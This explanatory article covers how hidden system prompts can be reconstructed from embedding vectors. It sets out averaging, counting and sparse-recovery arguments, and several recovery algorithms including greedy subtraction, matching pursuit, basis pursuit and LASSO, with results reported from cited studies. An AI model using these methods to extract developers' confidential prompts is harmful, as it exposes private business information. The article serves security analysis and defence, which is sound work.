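# Recovering hidden prompts from embeddings: average input embeddings and prompt-level representations

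## What is embedding-based prompt inversion?

Embedding-based prompt inversion is the attempt to reconstruct a prompt from vectors that a neural network computes from it. A prompt is the text a language model receives before it writes an answer, and a vector here is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Attackers are most interested in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's messages and often hides from the user. The system prompt may contain business rules, private information, or wording a competitor would like to copy.

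An attacker can sometimes recover a text exactly from its embedding, although developers often assume that embeddings are safe to store or pass on because nobody can read them. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested this on text-embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for search or comparison. Their attack exactly reconstructed 24.5% of short general instructions and 47.4% of short instructions about health from the vectors of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

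Those vectors come from a network that has processed the whole text in order. A much cruder vector is the average of the entries that a language model looks up for each piece of the prompt before any further processing. How much of a hidden prompt could someone recover from that average? Would a vector computed by processing the whole prompt reveal more or less? What would either recovery rate imply for a real system prompt?

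### One prompt, from text to answer

A system prompt might read "Never reveal the discount code." A program called a tokenizer first splits it into tokens, which are units of text from a fixed vocabulary. Real tokenizers differ in where they split text, but if each word and the full stop are one token each, this prompt has six tokens. Each token has a number in the vocabulary, so an observer who has the six numbers in order and the vocabulary can recover the text.

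The model then looks up each token in its embedding matrix, a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The row is the token's input embedding. Our observer now has six vectors, one per token, in order. *DP-Forward* (2023), a paper on protecting text by adding noise inside a language model, describes an attack that finds the nearest row in the table for each vector. The paper tested the attack with the public table of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Without noise, each vector is a copy of its row, so the match is easy to find.

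Next, the six vectors pass through the model's layers. Each layer replaces the vector at each position with a new one, called a hidden state, which mixes in information from other positions. In decoder-only models, which generate text from left to right, information moves only forwards. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) formally states that one pass through the model produces one last-layer vector per position, and that the vector at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t. So the hidden state at "reveal" reflects "Never reveal" but nothing about a discount, and only the state at the full stop reflects all six tokens. Someone who can see a whole layer has six vectors, compared with one for someone who gets only the last-token state.

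An attack is far easier with six vectors than with one. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, two different prompts almost never produce the same last-token state. That single vector therefore identifies the prompt in principle, but their reconstruction algorithm uses the states at every position. It tries vocabulary tokens until one reproduces the first vector, fixes that token, and repeats this for each later vector. They left an efficient method for using only the last vector to future work.

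From the last hidden state, h, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary by multiplying h by a matrix W. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p = softmax(Wh)

The result is again one vector, though a long one. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) reports a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens and an estimated hidden-state length of about 4,600 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper also shows that an observer with enough of these probabilities can recover h, up to a linear transformation, so the two stages differ less than they appear to. In a live service, the user's message follows the system prompt, so the state that produces the first word of the answer depends on both texts.

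Finally, the model picks a token, appends it and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Most outside observers see only this text, although some services also return a few probabilities. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, studied levels of access from the full probability vector down to text alone.

### Two kinds of average

The mean input embedding is the average of the rows that the model looked up. With e₁ to eₙ for the input embeddings of an n-token prompt, it is

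m = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

No layer has run at this point, so the row for "code" is the same in a prompt about discounts as in one about software. Shuffling the tokens doesn't change m.

A prompt-level representation is also one vector for the whole prompt, but it comes from a network that has processed the prompt in order. Engineers build it in several ways. One is to keep only the hidden state of the final token, hₙ. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) treats this vector as the prompt's representation on the ground that the last position has taken in everything before it, and the survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025) calls it the most common choice for decoder-only models. Another is mean pooling, which averages the hidden states at all positions:

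r = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Readers probably confuse the two formulas because they differ by only one letter. The field's vocabulary adds to the confusion. For example, *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) lists mean pooling as a way to aggregate "token embeddings", though those vectors have already gone through the network. Anyone with the embedding matrix can compute m by averaging the rows for the prompt's tokens, whereas computing r requires running the model. Shuffling the prompt generally changes r, because each hidden state depends on the tokens before it.

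Mean pooling also spreads context unevenly. In a decoder-only model, h₁ depends only on the first token, yet it counts as much in the average as hₙ. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that pooling over a prompt's tokens did not improve alignment, its measure of representation quality, and that late single positions often did about as well. *Hierarchical Token Prepending*, by contrast, found that last-token vectors got sharply worse as inputs grew longer, while mean pooling held up. Both results concern how well a vector represents meaning, which may not predict how well an attacker can recover the prompt's words from it.

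### What the attacker has besides the vector

An attacker who has a vector needs some way to link its numbers to text. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) defines the task as finding a function f such that f(φ(x)) ≈ x, where φ is the encoder, the network that turned the text x into a vector. The methods an attacker can use depend on what they know about φ.

When φ is the mean input embedding, anyone with the embedding matrix can compute φ for any text and check a guess exactly. Published model weights include this matrix. Doing the same for a prompt-level representation requires the network's architecture and all its parameters, not just this matrix. Song and Raghunathan (2020) call this white-box access in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*.

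In the weaker position, called black-box access, the attacker can submit texts to the encoder and see the vectors it returns, but can't see its internals. Any paying customer of a commercial service has this access. Elaasar and Lopes assume an attacker who has it, holds a stolen vector, and knows which encoder produced that vector.

Query access also lets the attacker create pairs of texts and vectors and train a decoder on them. Elaasar and Lopes used roughly 8.8 million web passages for this. An attacker who can't query the encoder needs leaked pairs instead. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* uses a small leaked set to train a substitute for the encoder. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) compared published attacks in *Embedding Inference Attack* and found none that worked without either the encoder or some material leaked from it. They also showed that an attacker who doesn't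 know which encoder a search system uses can sometimes identify it from a list of known models by sending the system well-chosen queries and comparing the documents it returns.

A list of candidate prompts helps an attacker in a different way, by making guessing feasible. Without one, there are too many possibilities to try: a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens allows about 10³⁰ six-token sequences, and Song and Raghunathan ruled out enumeration because the number of sequences grows exponentially with length. But an attacker who suspects that a company copied its system prompt from one of a thousand public templates can compute a vector for each template and look for the match. This attack recognizes a prompt rather than reconstructing it, so a high success rate would be little evidence that the attacker could recover a prompt that is not on the list.

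Nikolaou and colleagues mention that an outsider could get the vector from a leaked cache of intermediate results or a shared computing pipeline. *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) treats a deliberately exposed hidden representation as a separate type of interface, distinct from services that return confidence scores or only a label.

### What counts as recovery

Researchers define inversion differently. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) work from a model's answers and accept any prompt that would produce similar ones. That standard is too loose for someone worried about a secret in the system prompt, because a prompt can produce similar answers without containing the secret. Researchers who work from vectors mostly try to recover the original text, and they commonly use four scores to evaluate the result.

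- **Exact match** is the share of prompts that the attack reconstructs completely under a stated rule; Elaasar and Lopes, for example, ignore capital letters and strip whitespace.
- **Token F1** is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of recovered tokens that occur in the true prompt, and recall, the share of the true prompt's tokens that occur in the reconstruction.
- **BLEU** measures how many short runs of consecutive words, usually up to four, the reconstruction shares with the original, and so it rewards correct order.
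- **Cosine similarity** is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, here usually text embeddings of the original and the reconstruction, and equals 1 when they point the same way.

Suppose an attack on the example prompt returns "Never share the discount code." Five of its six tokens are right, so token F1 is 5/6, or about 0.83, while exact match is zero. An attack that returned all six correct tokens in the wrong order would have a token F1 of 1, but its exact match would still be zero. This is a natural result of inverting the mean input embedding, which contains no information about token order, and it is one reason scores from different studies are hard to compare.

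### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

Song and Raghunathan came closest to running the same test on both kinds of vector. They ran sentences from books through BERT and its smaller relative ALBERT, then tried to recover the set of words in each sentence from mean-pooled vectors at layers 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. They also tested the mean input embedding, the average of the word vectors before any layer has run, which they call layer 0.

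The first method searched directly for words that would reproduce the target vector, and it did much worse on deeper layers. The second method trained a linear map from the deep vector to the layer-0 average, then solved for the words from that average. Its results fell much less with depth. On BERT's sentence vectors, F1 was 0.87 out of 100 with the direct search and 49.7 with the map, when the map's training sentences also came from books. Both methods were given the same vectors, so a low recovery rate may reflect a weak attack and doesn't establish how much text the vector holds.

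Song and Raghunathan used mean pooling throughout, so they did not test the last-token state. They scored the recovered words as unordered sets and plotted the layer-by-layer results without giving the numbers. Their models were encoders from before the era of chat systems, and none of their texts was a system prompt. Nobody appears to have published a matched comparison on a current decoder-only model, with the same prompts, attacker knowledge and scores for both vectors. Later studies mostly test only one of the two vectors. For example, *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) recovered roughly half the tokens of 16-token Wikipedia passages from last-token states alone.

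## What does an average of input embeddings keep of a prompt?

Without a matched experiment to go on, this section starts with what an attacker could learn from the average in principle. At best, an attacker can learn which tokens a prompt contains and in what proportions, but never their order. How much of this the attacker can recover depends on the embedding matrix and on what a system does to the average before the attacker sees it.

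### The average as a matrix product

The count vector x has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. Each entry is the number of times that token occurs in the prompt. For "Never reveal the discount code.", six entries are 1 and the rest are 0. This vector is equivalent to the bag of tokens, which lists the tokens in a text with their counts but not their order.

Now turn the embedding matrix on its side, so that each token's vector is a column, and call it E. The product Ex adds up the vectors of the prompt's tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens, n, gives the mean input embedding (the m of the earlier formula):

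y = Ex / n

This formula depends only on the prompt's token counts and length. "Reveal the code, never the key" and "Reveal the key, never the code" contain the same seven tokens, including the comma, so they have the same x and the same average. The instructions are opposites, but no algorithm can determine from y alone which one was used. To put the tokens in order, an attacker has to rely on a language prior, meaning what they can guess about a text from knowledge of language. That helps little here because both sentences are good English.

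The average also loses the prompt's length. Pasting a prompt in twice doubles both the counts and the number of tokens, so the average stays the same, E(2x)/(2n) = Ex/n. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018), a paper on networks that combine the vectors of neighbouring points in a graph, proves that a mean can't distinguish two bags that contain the same items in the same proportions, but that with suitably chosen vectors it can distinguish any bags whose proportions differ.

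An attacker who has worked out the exact proportions of the tokens can usually recover their counts too. The counts must be either the smallest whole numbers in those proportions or a multiple of them. If any token occurs exactly once, the smallest numbers are the right ones, and most prompts contain at least one such token.

Systems that compare vectors often rescale each one to a norm (geometric length) of 1. The attacker then has

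y / ‖y‖ = Ex / ‖Ex‖

and n has dropped out altogether. Only the direction of the average is left, and two bags with different proportions can share a direction.

### How two prompts can share an average

Suppose a vocabulary has only five words, with three coordinates each:

- the = (1, 0, 0)
- never = (0, 1, 0)
- reveal = (0, 0, 1)
- code = (1, 1, 0)
- key = (0, 1, 1)

The embeddings of the bag {never, reveal, the, code} add up to (2, 2, 1), and so do those of {the, the, never, key}. Both bags have four tokens, so both have the average (0.5, 0.5, 0.25), and an attacker can't tell from it whether the prompt mentioned the code or the key. This is because the embeddings in the table happen to satisfy reveal + code = the + key, so swapping one pair for the other doesn't change the average.

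A fourth coordinate that is 1 for "code" and 0 for every other word separates the two bags. The first now adds up to (2, 2, 1, 1) and the second to (2, 2, 1, 0). The first is also now the only four-token bag with its sum. The fourth coordinate fixes the number of "code" tokens at one, the first coordinate then allows one "the", and only "never" and "reveal" can make up the rest of the sum.

Normalising the vector would bring the ambiguity back. The three-token bag {the, code, key} also sums to (2, 2, 1, 1). Its average is larger because its sum is divided by three instead of four, but rescaling both averages to norm 1 removes that difference.

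An embedding matrix with 4,096 coordinates and 128,000 tokens has far more columns than rows, so there are a huge number of ways to combine token vectors so that they cancel out. But most of these combinations involve fractional amounts of thousands of tokens and don't correspond to any pair of prompts. Two prompts of equal length, with token counts x and x′, have the same average only if E(x − x′) = 0, where the entries of x − x′ are integers and almost all of them are zero.

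This is a sparse recovery problem, which means finding the few non-zero entries of a long vector from a shorter vector of linear measurements. *A Survey on Compressive Sensing* (Mousavi, Rezaee and Ayanzadeh, 2019) reviews several conditions under which the solution is unique. One of them, the restricted isometry property, implies that every sufficiently small set of columns is linearly independent, meaning that no column in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If this holds for all sets of 1,000 columns, then two bags with at most 500 distinct tokens each can share an average only if they contain the same tokens in the same proportions.

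The three-coordinate table could not pass such a test, because any four vectors in three dimensions are linearly dependent. In 4,096 dimensions, 1,000 vectors can be independent, but Mousavi and colleagues note that checking the property for a large matrix is computationally infeasible. Random matrices with enough rows have it with high probability, but training doesn't produce random matrices.

Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, estimated that a sample of 20,000 token vectors from a small DeepSeek model used more than 90% of the 1,536 available dimensions. This is indirect evidence that widespread collisions like those in the toy example are unlikely in trained tables, though individual tokens could still have nearly the same vector. BERT, for instance, has 994 placeholder tokens whose vectors have an average norm of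 1.161 but typically differ from their common mean by only 0.125. No ordinary prompt contains these tokens, but they show that two entries in a table can be almost interchangeable.

### Does the vector have enough room?

A counting argument gives a different kind of limit. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, point out that a vector with d coordinates of b bits each can distinguish at most 2^(db) texts. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the number of tokens L that one vector can encode therefore satisfies

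L ≤ d × b / log₂V

A 4,096-dimensional vector with 16 bits per dimension holds 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so a 500-token prompt needs at most about 8,500 bits, and the vector has room for around 3,860 tokens at that rate. A bag of tokens leaves out their order, which saves about 3,770 bits if all 500 are different and brings the total down to roughly 4,700.

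So an average has enough bits to encode the bag, but different bags can still get the same vector. In the five-word example, three 16-bit coordinates hold 48 bits, and distinguishing the 70 possible four-token bags takes only a little over 6 bits, yet some bags collided. In the extreme case, if every token had the same vector, every prompt would have the same average, no matter how many bits the average had.

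Kuratov and colleagues also tested how much text a single vector can hold. For each text, they searched for an input vector that would make a frozen language model generate it. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of a book from one vector with over 99% accuracy, but only 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. This is partly because the model can predict some of an ordinary text without help from the vector. A follow-up, *Progressive Cramming* (2026), found that the frozen model reconstructing the text limits the capacity.

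These numbers are not estimates for averages, because the search could choose whichever vector worked best, while the prompt and the embedding matrix determine the average. *Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors* (2018) is closer to this case because it tried to recover words from sums of ordinary word vectors. For one combination of dictionary size and dimension, the limit was around 20 words in the general case.

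The information lost with token order can be calculated the same way. Twenty distinct tokens have 20! possible orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so specifying one takes about 61 bits, or 18% of the 339-bit maximum for a 20-token text. The share rises with length, to about 44% for 500 distinct tokens, though real prompts repeat tokens and so have fewer distinct orders.

Grammar makes up for much of the lost token order. The seven tokens of "Reveal the code, never the key" have 2,520 distinct orders, and a fluent reader would rule out nearly all of them. But neither grammar nor the average can settle whether the prompt says to reveal the code or the key, even though that takes only one more bit of information.

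### Weighting, shared directions, rounding and noise

The formula y = Ex/n assumes that every token counts equally and that the attacker sees the exact result, but neither may be true in practice.

**Frequency weighting.** Some systems give frequent words less weight when they average. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) mentions a well-known scheme for this, smooth inverse frequency. If each token has a weight, the sum becomes EDx, where D is a diagonal matrix of the weights. An attacker who knows the weights can multiply each column of E by its weight and proceed as before, so in exact arithmetic weighting hides nothing unless a weight is zero. But weighting shrinks the contribution of common words, including "not" and "never", which makes them easier to lose in rounding or noise. This matters for system prompts, where losing one of those words can reverse an instruction.

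**Shared directions.** Token vectors often have a component in common. If each vector is a shared part c plus an individual part rᵢ, then

y = c + (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

The shared part is the same for every prompt, so an attacker learns nothing from it, and anyone with the embedding matrix can compute and subtract it. It can be large. In BERT's embedding table, Hadfield found a shared component with norm 0.937, compared with an average norm of 1.410 for the token vectors.

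Current models differ a lot in this respect. In a single-author preprint, Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, measured the average cosine similarity between pairs of token vectors in six models and got values from 0.01 for DeepSeek-V3-Base to 0.45 for SmolLM2-135M. Averaging magnifies even a small overlap, because the individual parts partly cancel and the shared part doesn't. If tokens have equal norms and an average pairwise cosine of ρ, two unrelated prompts of n randomly chosen tokens have averages with a cosine of roughly

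nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 100-token prompts, this gives a cosine of about 0.5 at DeepSeek's value and 0.99 at SmolLM2's. An attacker whose guess has a cosine of 0.99 to the target may therefore have learned nothing about the prompt unless they first subtract the shared part.

The shared part seems to be mainly a by-product of how models learn to predict tokens. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) attributes it to the output table, the matrix W that turns the last hidden state into scores. According to *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025), ordinary gradient descent changes the output vectors by amounts that add up to zero, so their mean doesn't change. Adam, a widely used training method, rescales these changes, so they may no longer add up to zero.

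Models that use one table for both input and output should have the same shift in their input embeddings. Shravan's figures fit this explanation. DeepSeek-V3-Base and Qwen3-32B, which keep the tables separate, have cosines of 0.01 and 0.02, while the Llama, Gemma and SmolLM2 models, which share one table, range from 0.06 to 0.45. Five models of very different sizes are too few to confirm the explanation.

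**Rounding.** Replacing one token with another changes the average by only (eᵢ − eⱼ)/n, so detecting the change in a longer prompt requires more precision. For BERT's 768-coordinate embeddings, the norms that Hadfield reports imply that swapping one typical token for another in a 500-token prompt changes each coordinate by about 0.0001. A typical coordinate of the average is about 0.03. At that size, the float16 number format has a rounding error of at most 0.000015, well below the change. With bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format, the error can reach 0.00012. An attacker can pool evidence from all 768 coordinates, so the swap may still be detectable, but by a much smaller margin.

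For the word "run", Shravan found that the nearest vectors in most of the tables belonged to variants such as "Run" or the same word with a space in front. Across the word groups with the cleanest measurements, about two thirds of the five nearest neighbours were such variants. Rounding is therefore likely to hide swaps that change only capital letters or spacing before it hides swaps that change the word itself. That would lower a strict exact-match score without protecting much of the prompt's content.

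Mousavi and colleagues describe an extreme form of rounding that keeps only the sign of each measurement. A 4,096-dimensional vector would then hold 4,096 bits, fewer than the 4,700 needed to give each 500-token bag its own vector, so some bags would have to share one. But nearly all possible bags are gibberish, so ordinary prompts might still be recoverable.

**Added noise.** A system can also deliberately add random noise. If it adds noise to the finished average, the noise stays the same size while each token's effect shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of tokens in the prompt. If it adds independent noise to each token vector before averaging, much of the noise cancels, so each token's effect relative to the noise shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. For the same amount of noise per vector, adding noise to the average therefore hides individual tokens better, and its advantage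 grows with prompt length.

Mousavi and colleagues cite a theorem showing that, for matrices with a strong enough restricted isometry property, the error in the recovered vector is at most a constant times the size of the noise. Token proportions are multiples of 1/n, so an attacker who knows n and keeps the error below 1/(2n) can recover the bag exactly by rounding each proportion to the nearest multiple. If every copy gets fresh noise, an attacker who collects several noisy averages of the same prompt can also average out the noise.

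### Topics are easier to preserve than wording

Freyaldenhoven, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, recently worked out what averaged word vectors preserve when the goal is to summarize a document. His theory assumes that a document mixes K topics and that the writer draws each word independently from the resulting distribution. Let θₖ be the share of topic k, and let cₖ be the average word vector of a document entirely about that topic. The expected average of the document's word vectors is then

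μ = θ₁c₁ + θ₂c₂ + … + θ_K c_K

If a system prompt is 70% refund rules and 30% instructions about tone, its expected average lies 70% of the way from the "tone" vector to the "refund" vector. This follows from the linearity of averages and holds even for random word vectors. Under further assumptions, different mixtures have different expected averages, so someone who has μ can recover the topic shares.

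The result has three limits. The actual average of an N-word document differs from μ by an error that shrinks only as 1/√N, so short prompts give noisy estimates of the topics. The vectors also need at least K − 1 dimensions, which is hardly a constraint at 4,096. Finally, Freyaldenhoven proves that different mixtures stay distinct only for word vectors built in a particular way from co-occurrence statistics. For pretrained vectors this remains an assumption, and he doesn't study the input embeddings of language models.

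The theory treats deviation from μ as error, but an attacker needs that deviation to recover a prompt's wording. Two prompts with the same topic mixture but different discount codes have the same μ, so only the deviation reveals which words the writer chose. In the theory's ideal construction, words whose probabilities across topics are proportional get identical vectors, so swapping one for the other leaves the average unchanged. This is harmless for sorting documents by subject, but if "always" and "never" were equally common in every topic, a permission and a prohibition that differed only in those words would have the same average.

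## How can the tokens be recovered from the average?

An attacker who has the average y and the embedding matrix E needs to find the token counts x that satisfy y = Ex/n. This system has one equation per coordinate and far more unknowns than equations, so it has infinitely many solutions if the unknowns can be any numbers. But a prompt uses only a small part of the vocabulary, and token counts can't be negative. The methods below differ mainly in how much they use these two facts.

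The five-word vocabulary with four coordinates is small enough to try them by hand:

- the = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- never = (0, 1, 0, 0)
- reveal = (0, 0, 1, 0)
- code = (1, 1, 0, 1)
- key = (0, 1, 1, 0)

The hidden prompt is again {never, reveal, the, code}, with the sum (2, 2, 1, 1).

### Listing the nearest tokens

The simplest attack lists the tokens whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the average. In the toy example, "code" scores 0.91, "key" 0.67, "the" and "never" 0.63 each, and "reveal" 0.32. "Key" ranks second even though it isn't in the prompt, because its vector overlaps with those of "never" and "reveal".

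Longer prompts make this worse. Suppose every token has a random vector of norm 1 in d dimensions. A token that occurs once in an n-token prompt adds 1/n to its own dot product with the average, while the other tokens add random noise with a typical size of 1/√(nd). The signal is √(d/n) times as large as the noise. In 4,096 dimensions, this ratio is about 14 for a 20-token prompt, which makes the tokens easy to spot. For a 500-token prompt it is below 3, and in a vocabulary of 128,000, about 270 absent tokens would outscore a typical token from the prompt by chance.

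With learned vectors, this method fails with far fewer words in the text, because words similar to those in the text also lie close to the average. *Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors* reports that it could recover only two words with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 300 dimensions. Khodak (2018), in *On the Compressed Sensing Properties of Word Embeddings*, found that a word in a real document can even have a negative dot product with the sum of the document's word vectors, which would put it far down the list.

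### Greedy selection with subtraction

A better attack removes each token from the sum once it has found it, so that strong tokens stop hiding weaker ones. It needs the prompt's length n, or a guess at it:

1. Multiply the average by n to get the sum, r = ny.
2. Find the token i whose vector eᵢ is closest to r, and add it to the bag.
3. Subtract that vector from the sum, r ← r − eᵢ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the bag contains n tokens.

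*Statistical Mechanics of Semantic Compression* (2025) uses the same loop but stops it early to produce a shorter message with a similar sum.

In the toy example, the loop first picks "code", which leaves (1, 1, 1, 0). The closest vector to this is "key", and subtracting it leaves (1, 0, 0, 0), which is exactly "the". These three tokens add up to the right sum but don't match the prompt. An attacker who knows that the prompt has four tokens can tell that something went wrong, because the remainder reaches zero after three, but the loop has no step for removing "key".

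White, Togneri and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Bags of Words from the Sums of their Word Embeddings*, used a greedy algorithm to turn sums of word vectors back into bags of words. To their knowledge, this was the first work of its kind, and they describe their evidence that the algorithm recovers the words as qualitative. They also proved that choosing the best set of vectors is NP-hard, which means no known efficient algorithm solves every case. Their proof starts from a problem already known to be hard, deciding whether some of the integers in a list add up to zero, and rewrites it as a choice of vectors. The result doesn't protect an ordinary prompt because it only covers the worst case.

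### Orthogonal matching pursuit

Orthogonal matching pursuit also adds one token at a time, but after each addition it recalculates the weights of all the tokens chosen so far. Mousavi and colleagues give it as a loop with two steps, starting from an empty set S and weights w = 0:

1. Add to S the token j with the largest |(y − Ew) · eⱼ|.
2. Set w to the weights on S that minimize ‖Ew − y‖².

A non-negative version considers only positive dot products in step 1 and only non-negative weights in step 2.

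The recalculation can prevent the greedy method's mistake. If the attacker first rescales the toy vectors to equal norm, the method picks "code" and gives it too large a weight. The remainder points slightly more towards "reveal" than towards "key", so the method picks "reveal", then "the" and "never", and the weights end up correct. Without the rescaling, it picks "key" second and ends up with the same wrong bag as before.

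A theorem cited by Mousavi and colleagues guarantees recovery of any bag of k distinct tokens within k steps if a constant δ is below 1/√(k + 1). This δ measures how far any k + 1 columns of E can be from orthogonal, and for vectors of norm 1 it is at least as large as the highest cosine between any two tokens. With 100 distinct tokens, the limit is about 0.1, so the guarantee doesn't apply if even one pair of tokens anywhere in the vocabulary has a higher cosine. In a trained table, pairs like "run" and "Run" almost certainly do.

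The method can still work without the guarantee but is unreliable. Khodak tested the non-negative version on two kinds of word vectors. With squared-norm vectors, which come from a simple statistical model of how words occur together, it recovered the exact bag almost as often as the best method. With GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, it did poorly. One likely cause is that a wrong token, once chosen, stays in the set. Mousavi and colleagues describe a variant, compressive sampling matching pursuit, that adds extra candidates at every step and then keeps only those with the largest weights.

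### Basis pursuit

Basis pursuit considers the whole vocabulary at once. If w holds the unknown proportions of the V tokens, its non-negative version is

minimize w₁ + w₂ + … + w_V, subject to Ew = y and every wᵢ ≥ 0

The attacker wants the solution with the fewest non-zero entries, but finding it is NP-hard in general. Minimizing the sum instead is a linear program, which standard software can solve, and it gives the same solution under certain conditions.

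For the toy prompt, the program returns the wrong bag. The correct answer gives four tokens a weight of 0.25 each, for a total of 1. The bag of "the", "code" and "key" fits the average equally well with weights of 0.25 each, and the program returns it because its total is only 0.75. The attacker can fix this by requiring the weights to add up to 1, as they do in a true average of any prompt, whatever its length. The correct bag is then the only solution. The attacker can't do this if a system has rescaled the average to norm 1.

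Khodak proved exactly when the program works, assuming that the token vectors are in general position (no unlucky alignments). There must be a direction a and a positive number b such that

a · eᵢ = b for every token in the prompt, and a · eⱼ < b for every other token

Geometrically, a flat surface passes through all of the prompt's tokens, with the rest of the vocabulary and the origin on the same side. If the proportions must add up to 1, b no longer has to be positive, which is why the tokens in the toy example can then be recovered.

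The condition depends only on which tokens occur, not on how often. Unlike the restricted isometry property, it is also efficient to check for a given set of tokens. So a developer could test, without running the attack, whether basis pursuit would recover a particular system prompt from its average.

If the average contains rounding errors or noise, no set of proportions may fit it exactly. A related method called LASSO allows a small misfit:

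minimize ½‖y − Ew‖² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_V|)

A larger λ gives fewer tokens and a looser fit, and the result depends heavily on its value. In the same experiment where nearest-token lookup recovered two words, LASSO with λ fixed at 0.02 recovered five. The researchers then scanned all values of λ from 0 to 1 and collected every word that received a weight. They kept the 300 words with the highest weights, one for each dimension of the vectors, and solved the resulting system of equations exactly, which recovered 36 words. A system designer who tested only nearest-token lookup would have concluded that an average of three words was safe.

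### Rounding to whole numbers

The methods that solve for weights return decimals, so an attacker who knows the prompt's length n can multiply them by n and round to get each token's count. If a four-token prompt yields weights of 0.26, 0.25, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.01, the counts are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. An attacker who doesn't know n can try different lengths and look for one that makes all the products close to whole numbers.

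The attacker can then check the rounded bag against y. If collisions are as rare as the previous section suggests, a match is strong evidence that the bag is correct.

Mousavi and colleagues report that requiring whole numbers during the search improves recovery but makes even the basis pursuit problem NP-hard. The practical compromise is to solve with decimals and round afterwards.

Knowing part of the prompt also helps. Many system prompts start with a stock phrase such as "You are a helpful assistant". An attacker who knows n and guesses the phrase can subtract its token embeddings from the sum, which leaves fewer unknown tokens to find.

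### How many tokens can these methods recover?

Recovery depends on the dimension d, the vocabulary size V and the number of distinct tokens k. Repeated tokens don't add to k, because they change a weight and not the number of non-zero weights. For random vectors, one estimate of the dimension that basis pursuit needs is

d = 2k ln(V/k) + 1.25k

With d = 4,096 and V = 128,000, this gives about 300 distinct tokens. Doubling the vocabulary would reduce the number only to about 270, while doubling the dimension would raise it to about 700. The vocabulary matters less because it appears only inside the logarithm. An attacker who could restrict the vocabulary to 30,000 likely tokens, for example by leaving out other languages, would raise the number to about 420.

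The constants in this formula are less certain than its form. Mousavi and colleagues give a condition of the same form for random matrices, with an unspecified constant in front. They also give a condition for LASSO, d > 2k ln(V − k), under which 4,096 dimensions would be enough for only about 174 tokens. *Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors* calculates limits from the geometry of the problem for a vocabulary of 10,000, and the formula's answers lie between its two sets of numbers:

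| Dimensions | Formula above | Limit for most sets of words | Limit for every set of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 11 | 3 |
| 300 | 22 | 41 | 11 |
| 600 | 50 | 97 | 25 |

So 300 tokens is a rough estimate, and the true limit for typical sets of random vectors could be nearly twice as high. That is still far below the roughly 4,700 tokens that the bit count in the previous section allows, because basis pursuit treats the proportions as arbitrary decimals. It therefore doesn't use most of what the attacker could infer from the token counts being whole numbers.

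### Learned vectors can beat random ones

In theory, learned word vectors should be bad for recovery, because training gives related words similar vectors, which are hard to tell apart. One standard theorem, which Mousavi and colleagues cite, guarantees that basis pursuit recovers a text with k distinct words if k < ½(1 + 1/μ), where μ is the highest cosine between any two word vectors. If two words in the vocabulary have a cosine of 0.5, the guarantee covers only texts with a single distinct word.

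Experiments on real text found the opposite. Vectors trained on Amazon reviews needed only half as many dimensions as random vectors for near-perfect recovery. Arora, Khodak and colleagues (2018) presented the result in *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs*, and Khodak's thesis, which builds on that work, describes the test in detail. Khodak took 200 documents from each of two collections used in sentiment research, one of short texts and one of film reviews that were on average more than ten times longer. He added up the word vectors of each document, ran basis pursuit on the sum, and scored the recovered words by F1. He varied the dimension from 50 to 1,600.

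At 200 dimensions, the learned vectors did better than random ones on real documents but worse when Khodak replaced the documents with randomly chosen words. He explains this with the flat surface from the previous proof. Words that often appear together have vectors in the same region, so a surface through them can more easily leave the rest of the vocabulary on one side. The vectors of random words are scattered, so a surface through all of them is more likely to have other words on both sides.

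*Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors* reports a similar effect with a dictionary of 538,116 words. The researchers chose a word at random and averaged half of its nearest neighbours. They could recover more than 90 words from such an average, compared with around 20 in the general case. The test is demanding because the other half of the neighbours, which were not in the average, lay in the same region.

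In *Capturing Word Order in Averaging Based Sentence Embeddings*, Lee, Camacho Collados and colleagues (2020) tested basis pursuit on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences of up to 25 words, using 300-dimensional fastText vectors with a vocabulary of two million words. It recovered the complete bag of words for 99.8% of the sentences. The formula for random vectors predicts a limit of about 11 distinct words for this dimension and vocabulary, so recovery worked much better on real sentences than the formula suggests.

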